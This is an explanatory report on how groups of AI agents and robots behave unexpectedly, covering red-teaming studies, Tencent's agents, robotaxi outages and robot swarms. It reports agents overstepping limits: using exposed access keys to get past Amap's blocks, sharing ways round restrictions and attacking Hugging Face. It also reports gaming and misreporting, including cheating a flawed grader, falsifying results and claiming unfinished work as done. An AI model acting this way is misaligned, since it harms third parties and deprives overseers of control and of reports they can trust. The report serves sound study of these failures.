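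The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a long time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were describing. The investigators could not rule out that some of the agents helping them had lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that the original agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The overall counts are more reliable than the stories about individual agents. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

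### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents that interact with people as well as with one another. In February 2026 they set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, messages and a lasting memory. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual computer, and could use email and the chat service Discord, run commands, and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

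The study presents eleven cases. Agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information, consumed resources without limit and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Some reported that they had finished a job when they had not. In the first case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its email account and did so after the researcher confirmed. It lost the use of its email without making sure that the secret was gone, and the researcher had no authority to approve the reset.

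The agents also did surprisingly little on their own. They had two ways of acting on their own schedule but rarely used them, and they kept asking people for detailed instructions. Even when a participant who owned neither agent told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages, both ended the exchange themselves after about an hour.

One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering the same messages because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers needed several days to find wording that worked. This is a small-scale example of Wiener's badly worded wish, and people could correct it because each failed attempt did little harm. People also started most of the agents' actions, so they were often nearby when something went wrong.

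Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures happen and did not estimate how often. They gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw does by default and did not follow its security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. A careful owner would have prevented some of these failures, but many owners are not careful.

### The agents on Tencent's cloud

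On 4 October 2026, a loose group of researchers called Swarmchasers published a first account of agents running on the servers of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The agents were trying to answer questions such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. They searched Amap, a map service that belongs to Tencent's rival Alibaba and blocks automated requests.

When Amap blocked them, the agents tried other routes, including third-party websites and access keys that other people had left publicly exposed. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. Most failed. TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* reports that nearly half of the 2,372 attempts counted up to 4 October ended at an empty map page or a login form. A few returned real information, but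 Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had broken through Amap's main safeguards.

Tencent confirmed that it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and that it had not intended this behaviour. Its review found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent had an interest in that conclusion, but Mint reports that the outside researchers also found no sign of real-time coordination. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers distinguish this activity from earlier swarms.

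The attempts ended on 8 October, four days after the first account appeared. Nobody has said publicly whether Tencent stopped the agents or the evaluation finished. Tencent has since promised tighter network controls and closer monitoring.

Swarmchasers watched from outside, so they could not identify the models or tell whether any agent had completed its task. TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* describes how they also interfered, hiding text on a website to attract the agents, with false claims about a service that could help them, and then answering the messages they received. The first message arrived on 7 October, so the exchange cannot explain the attempts of the previous nine days. The agents said they were only trying to answer users' questions accurately. An agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the requests were consistent with it.

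### Five simulated towns

Emergence AI, a company that develops AI agents, built a simulated town to see how groups of agents behave over weeks rather than hours. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each run for 15 days with ten agents. The copies differed only in the models used. The agents could move between more than 40 places, use over 120 tools, trade, and vote on new rules. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing and setting fires.

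| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate, with real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose fast until the agents died | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | None |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, close to deadlock |

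Some details would have been very hard to guess. The survivors in the mixed town decided to create a new member called Lux, prepared a welcome procedure and published a letter to it, but Lux never appeared. The broad outcomes were more predictable. The company ran each version several times, and although the numbers varied, each mixture of models produced the same general kind of society each time. The differences between these societies were also visible within the first week. A designer who had run the simulation once could therefore have roughly forecast the next run.

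Two of the towns ended when their last agents died, and the other three reached the time limit. The figures come from one representative run of each town, on a platform the company built and has an interest in promoting. Its measures also conflict in places. The company rates government in the Claude town as strong, but on its scale, approval above 85% is a sign of rubber-stamping. Akkil and colleagues say they did not design the study to rank models for practical use.

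### Two false alarms

Facebook's researchers trained two chatbots to bargain over objects such as books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but not readable English, and when the bots practised against each other, their messages drifted into repetitive phrases. The drift came from two learning machines adjusting to each other. The researchers understood the cause and changed the training to correct it, because they wanted bots that could bargain with people. Many news reports in 2017 claimed that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented their own language, and this misleading version still circulates.

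A similar rumour spread in November 2026, after disruptions at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary said an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports more ordinary explanations: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. Officials and the companies reported no evidence linking the disruptions to malicious AI.

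### Which cases show interaction

The Tencent agents are the clearest example of a common cause. They had similar tasks, worked in the same environment and met the same obstacle. They would probably have made much the same attempts if run one at a time, so their number made the problem larger but did not change its nature.

Faulty tasks led many of OpenAI's agents to look for ways to cheat, and interaction between the agents changed what happened next. Several agents came up with the same ideas independently. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had already begun exchanging messages elsewhere, and two agents invented personal mailboxes within hours of each other. But the attack on Hugging Face depended on agents using what others had found, and participation jumped after one of them posted a breakthrough. A designer who had tested a single agent on an impossible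 task might have seen it try to cheat, but would probably not have seen a campaign by 700 agents against another company.

This degree of organisation is surprising because Anthropic found that agents still have difficulty working as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. OpenAI's agents partly solved that problem by creating a hierarchy. Training may have helped, since a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations. The investigators did not pursue this explanation because it was outside their scope.

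DeepMind's agents shared a model, core instructions and a flawed grader, yet some cheated, some objected and some noticed nothing. What they shared does not by itself explain these differences, which evidently also depended on what each agent had read and when. The library increased the cheating, but to measure by how much, DeepMind would need to run the same agents without it.

In the simulated towns, the difference between the Claude and Grok populations is mainly evidence about the models, because each town contained ten copies of one model. The mixed town is better evidence of how interaction affects agents. Akkil and colleagues report that agents there behaved differently from agents running on the same model in a town of only that model. They conclude that designers should test the whole population and its surroundings, because testing the model alone can miss such changes. *Agents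 of Chaos* provides less evidence about interaction between agents, because most of the failures it describes began with a person talking to one agent.

### What people contributed

Human choices contributed to every case. OpenAI set its agents impossible tasks. Qubit reports that OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying by rewarding them only for obtaining the code. OpenAI then connected supposedly isolated agents to one store. DeepMind automatically published every accepted proof, credited only the first agent to submit one, and did not read the complaints. Tencent's evaluation required information that, according to TechRadar, only Amap displays.

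None of these choices was strange. Tests often contain mistakes, persistence is useful in an agent, and a shared store saves time and money. The harmful combination is easy to pick out afterwards but much harder to find beforehand among thousands of ordinary decisions. This supports the practical version of the argument, in which designers could in principle have foreseen the outcome but were unlikely to. Since designers will make mistakes, a safe system has to tolerate some human error.

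### What people had foreseen

The Cooperative AI Foundation writes that "none of this was unanticipated". Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that groups of agents might develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* had warned of rogue swarms. These warnings were correct about the kind of event, but they were too general for an engineer at OpenAI to work out which test to repair or which connection to remove.

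Earlier behaviour by OpenAI's own agents had provided more specific warnings. Clark reports that in mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were supposed to read the internet but not write on it, yet they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways round their restrictions. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out.

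Together with the messages in the software store since May, this gave OpenAI good reason to expect that agents with difficult tasks would communicate through any place where one could write and another could read. OpenAI could have prevented this particular board by giving each agent a separate store, without predicting the imaginary scorer or the choice of Hugging Face as a target. Separate stores would not have closed every route. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents were also exchanging files through outside services.

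## Evidence from networks of physical robots

Evidence of surprising group behaviour is much stronger for software agents than for physical robots. There is no well-documented case of a robot fleet setting up its own message board and chain of command, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Robots have produced fewer surprises than software agents partly because most robots can communicate less. OpenAI's agents exchanged ordinary text, in which an agent can describe any trick it finds. Most robots send only a few kinds of message, such as a position or a planned route, so a robot that found a shortcut could not describe it to the others. Experiments with robots are also expensive. A researcher can start a thousand copies of a software agent in minutes and repeat the run the next day, but a robotics laboratory has to build, charge and repair a thousand robots. People have therefore run fewer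 robot experiments that could produce surprises, so the small number seen so far gives little assurance about fleets that are larger or can exchange more kinds of message.

### What a body changes

Robots have to move to cause physical harm, which slows harm on a large scale. A software agent can message a thousand others in less time than a delivery robot needs to cross the street. Over short distances, though, a robot can move too fast for people to react. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver may need to react. Faulty commands can also spread quickly because they travel by radio, reaching every robot in a fleet before any of them has moved a metre.

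Manufacturing similarly limits the number of robots. If 100 software agents doubled in number every day, there would be more than 100,000 after ten days. A factory that started with 100 robots and built 100 more each day would have 1,100 in that time.

Robots also run out of energy and wear out. Brooks and Flynn (1989), in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, described a walking robot they were building at MIT that would walk for about 30 minutes and then need about four and a half hours of sunlight to recharge. A robot like this cannot operate out of control for long, but unlike a software agent, it remains a physical obstacle after it stops and may block a road.

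The greatest difference between robots and software is that robots can physically injure people, and restoring a backup does not undo an injury. Software can also do permanent harm, for example by leaking a secret, but many of its mistakes are reversible. DeepMind could let its agents cheat and study the records afterwards, but a company that tests heavy robots among people cannot responsibly wait for an accident to reveal a flaw.

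### How engineers build a swarm

Group behaviour that isn't programmed into any single robot can be dangerous, but engineers can also aim for it. To build a robot swarm, they decide what the group should achieve, then look for local rules that will produce it without a central controller.

Rodney Brooks and Anita Flynn had already used local rules inside a single robot called Genghis, which had six legs and weighed less than a kilogram. A central sequence set the order in which the legs lifted, but no central program determined where the feet landed. Each leg's own rules controlled the rest of its movement. A leg in the air swung forward and then came down, and whenever one leg swung forward, the other five pushed back a little, which moved the body. Of the 57 small programs that ran the robot, 48 were six identical sets of eight, one for each leg, and only five had any central role.

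Brooks and Flynn wanted to explore other planets with many cheap robots of one or two kilograms each instead of one large rover. In the title of their paper, "out of control" meant out of the control of operators on the ground. An operator on Earth has to wait minutes or hours to see the result of each command to a distant rover. A robot that responds to its own sensors can correct a slip immediately, so they expected full autonomy to make a mission more reliable. Their proposal addresses the delay condition for control by moving the feedback into the robot, which shortens the delay.

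They were also willing to give up much of people's control over the robots. The smallest robots they imagined, called gnats, could send signals to a spacecraft overhead but not receive them, so nobody could have sent them new orders. This lack of control is acceptable on a planet with nobody to hurt. Losing a few robots would hardly matter either, unless a design fault they all shared stopped the rest.

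In 2014, when most robot swarms had between 10 and 50 members, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal of Harvard University tested local rules on a swarm of 1,024 robots they had built. The robots, called Kilobots, are about three centimetres wide and vibrate to slide across a table. Each can exchange infrared messages with others up to 10 centimetres away, and can estimate a neighbour's distance but not its direction.

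The task was to form a shape. Every robot had the same program and the same picture of the target, and the researchers placed four specially programmed "seed" robots beside the crowd to mark where the shape should begin. Roughly, the rules were:

1. Work out how many steps you are from the seeds by adding one to the lowest number your neighbours are sending.
2. If the numbers around you indicate that you are on the outer edge of the crowd, you may start to move. Chance decides which robots go first, to prevent congestion.
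3. Follow the edge until you reach the seeds, then calculate your position from your distances to at least three stationary robots that know theirs.
4. Once inside the shape, keep following the edge until you are about to leave the shape or are next to a stationary robot with the same number as yours. Then stop for good.

The third rule uses geometry. Suppose the three stationary robots report that they are at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8), measured in centimetres, and the newcomer is 5 centimetres from each. The only point that fits these distances is (3, 4). Once the newcomer has calculated this position, it can help the next robot find its own.

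But errors can spread in the same way. If something pushes the robot at (6, 0) a centimetre to the right and it goes on reporting its old position, a newcomer at (3, 4) will calculate a position about 0.6 centimetres to the left of its true one, and pass part of the error on. The pushed robot has no sensor that can detect the push. Its neighbour at (0, 0) can detect that something is wrong, because the distance between them has changed from 6 to 7 centimetres although both robots should be standing still. The Harvard program used such comparisons to make a displaced robot recalculate its position. It also used them to detect a robot whose motor had stuck, which could then restart its motors or signal the others to go round it.

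The full swarm formed two different shapes without human intervention. Each took about 12 hours, with one robot joining the shape every 42 seconds on average. The researchers had proved mathematically that their rules would produce the shape, but found that the proof was not enough for a thousand real robots running for hours. Faults too rare to matter in a small group became inevitable at that scale, and could have stopped the whole process without these corrections.

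When about 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time, but the robots packed together differently. The designers could predict the bounds of the outcome (the rectangle) but not its details (which robot would end up where).

The robots also behaved in ways that idealised models of swarms do not predict. Queues formed behind slow robots. Moving robots accidentally pushed stationary ones out of line, which created sharp corners in the crowd, and these corners caused more collisions and grew sharper. A simulation could reproduce these effects only if it included collisions and differences between robots, which its designers might not think to include before watching the real machines. Simulation results are therefore more likely to hold for physical robots if they follow from the rules alone than if they depend on friction, contact or worn motors. The surprises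 here were harmless, because both shapes still formed, with some warping and small gaps.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

In 2017 Yasseri warned that a large number of self-driving cars might behave very differently from a few in a controlled setting. He imagined a car trained in Germany misjudging a junction full of cars trained in Italy. His example depended on differences between cars, but in some of the most disruptive failures since then, robotaxis (self-driving taxis) from one company stopped for the same reason at the same time.

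On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes Waymo robotaxis stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

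Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when it had few cars, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. When this one happened, the company had more than 2,500 vehicles in several cities. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help the whole fleet, which is about one person for every 36 cars.

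Such a system can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If 70 people each take a minute to answer a request, they can keep up with 60 requests a minute. If 90 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach anyone. A 50% increase in requests is therefore enough to cause a traffic jam. Testing one car would not reveal this, because a single car always gets a quick answer.

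The company counted 1,593 times when its cars stopped for two minutes or more during the worst of the power cut. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the car in the remaining 60 or so. CBS News gives 63 reported cases of cars stuck in junctions, so these may largely be the same cars.

Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, while KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing* gives the same explanation as the company, that there were too many requests. Both may have happened, but lost contact cannot explain the backlog, because a car with no connection could not have sent a request. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators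 for requiring one.

The power cut was a shared cause of the cars' problems, but interactions between the cars made its effects worse. The cars competed for the same 70 people, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote centre deals with each car separately.

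Waymo could still stop its fleet. It suspended the service at about 5:55 that evening, told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. But stopped cars were the problem, so an off switch would not have solved it. People outside the company also had trouble reaching it. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU reports that emergency workers waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that remote staff are there for when the cars cannot cope, and that companies should have to provide backup for a catastrophic failure.

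Waymo could probably have foreseen the backlog. It knew how many cars it had and how many people handled their requests for help, and power cuts are familiar. But it had not revised a precaution from its early days to suit a much larger fleet.

A similar failure occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the road. Some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu's fleet in the city has more than 1,000 cars, so perhaps a tenth of them stopped.

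The Chinese news site iFeng (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's central computers, which triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. It also reports that several drivers rear-ended other vehicles because they could not avoid the stopped cars in time. Nobody has officially confirmed this explanation, and in July The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause. If iFeng is right, a rule meant to reduce the risk from one malfunctioning car created a new danger by stopping dozens of cars on fast roads at once.

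People regained control slowly and by ordinary means. In April, The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported that China had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences. China began issuing them again after a safety review that ended in late June. iFeng describes a draft national standard that would require a car to handle a lost connection without remote help. It also reported that by 3 August passengers could again order Baidu's robotaxis in three districts of Wuhan.

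After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars more information about outages, but this did not prevent another failure on 4 July 2026, when cars got stuck in the traffic after San Francisco's fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis at major events and in emergencies. According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in an online register of incidents, some of the cars ran out of power and had to be towed. The dangers were also spreading to new places as Waymo expanded. By August it had reached 15 US cities, and according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for.

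### Why a million warehouse robots cause less trouble

Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. The robots are spread over several hundred sites, so they do not form one network, and Amazon decides almost everything about the places where they work. Its warehouses are therefore a weak test of whether numbers alone make robots unpredictable.

In a typical warehouse of this kind, low robots drive under sets of shelves and carry them to workers. Central software assigns jobs and coordinates traffic. The floor is flat, each robot uses markers on it to find its position, and barriers keep people out of the robots' area.

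Designers can prevent collisions by dividing the floor into squares and letting a robot enter a square only after reserving it. If the software never reserves a square for two robots at once, they cannot collide, whatever jobs they are doing. Designers can predict this bound on the robots' behaviour for ten robots or a thousand. But the reservation system does not guarantee that the work gets done. Four robots could stand in a ring, each waiting for the square occupied by the next, and none would ever move. The software therefore has to check for such rings when it plans routes, which is much easier for a central planner than for robots that see only their neighbours.

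The guarantee also depends on the robots being where the software has recorded them. A wheel may slip, or a box may fall on the floor. In July 2021, three robots collided and started a fire in a London warehouse owned by the grocer Ocado, even though they ran on a closed, centrally controlled grid. Still, a warehouse operator can usually stop every robot safely and lose only some business.

The warehouses are good evidence that a large network of machines need not become unpredictable. They are less useful to a designer of robots for public streets, because nobody can reserve space there for each cyclist.

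### What drone swarms have demonstrated

The number of drones flying together is a poor measure of how much they decide for themselves. Display companies fly more than 10,000 at once to draw pictures in the sky, but each drone follows a path that the designers planned beforehand. In 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University in China demonstrated much more autonomy with ten palm-sized drones, which they flew through a bamboo forest. Each drone found its own way using on-board cameras and computers, and shared its planned path so that the others could avoid it.

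Military claims are harder to check, because armies and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate and seldom publish their records. In 2021 a UN panel wrote that a type of attack drone used in Libya had been programmed to strike without a link to its operator. The panel described what the drone could do but did not establish that it had killed anyone in that way, though many newspapers presented this as the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill someone. Judging a claim about a swarm requires knowing whether a person approved each target, and whether the drones kept coordinating after losing radio contact with their operators. Without these details, the reports are better evidence of what armies want than of whether designers can predict or control the result.

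### One update for the whole fleet

In *fleet learning*, data from one robot changes how all of them behave. For example, a car records an unusual roadworks sign and sends the recording to the company. Engineers add it to the training data, test a new version of the software and send that version to all of the thousands of cars in the fleet.

A bad software update can also make thousands of robots fail in the same way. After the power cut, Waymo sent out fleet-wide updates to make its cars cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". This should shorten the queue for human help, but if the cars became too decisive in some rare situation, they would all make the same mistake.

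Companies can reduce this risk by trying an update on a few cars first. Suppose a new version makes a serious error once every 10,000 kilometres. If 25 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day, they will make three or four errors in a week on average, with only about a 3% chance of making none. If the company had updated 2,500 cars at once, they would have made about 50 errors on the first day. A small trial works for faults that appear in everyday driving. A fault that appears only when a third of a city loses power could go unnoticed for years in a trial of 25 cars, so the company would have to look for it with simulations and emergency drills.

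Under this arrangement, the robots do not change their own rules on the road. Engineers choose when the fleet learns, and they can inspect the new version or go back to the old one. They therefore have much more control than DeepMind had over what its agents learned from their shared library.

General AI models may weaken that distinction. Developers have begun to control robots with models that turn camera images and ordinary-language instructions into movements, such as Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Robots that use the same model are likely to share its faults, as software agents with a common model do. They could also exchange instructions in ordinary language, which would let one robot describe a shortcut to another.

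The robotaxi failures show that, as researchers found with software agents, machines running the same software can fail together and the few people supervising them can fall behind. Neither stoppage involved one car passing a strategy to another, so the failures don't show whether an unwanted strategy can spread between robots. Researchers could test this by giving groups of robots a general model and a task with a tempting shortcut, and letting only some of the groups communicate. Until someone has run such tests, a cautious designer could restrict robots to a fixed set of messages, such as positions and reserved routes, and have a separate controller limit their speed and force regardless of the model's commands.
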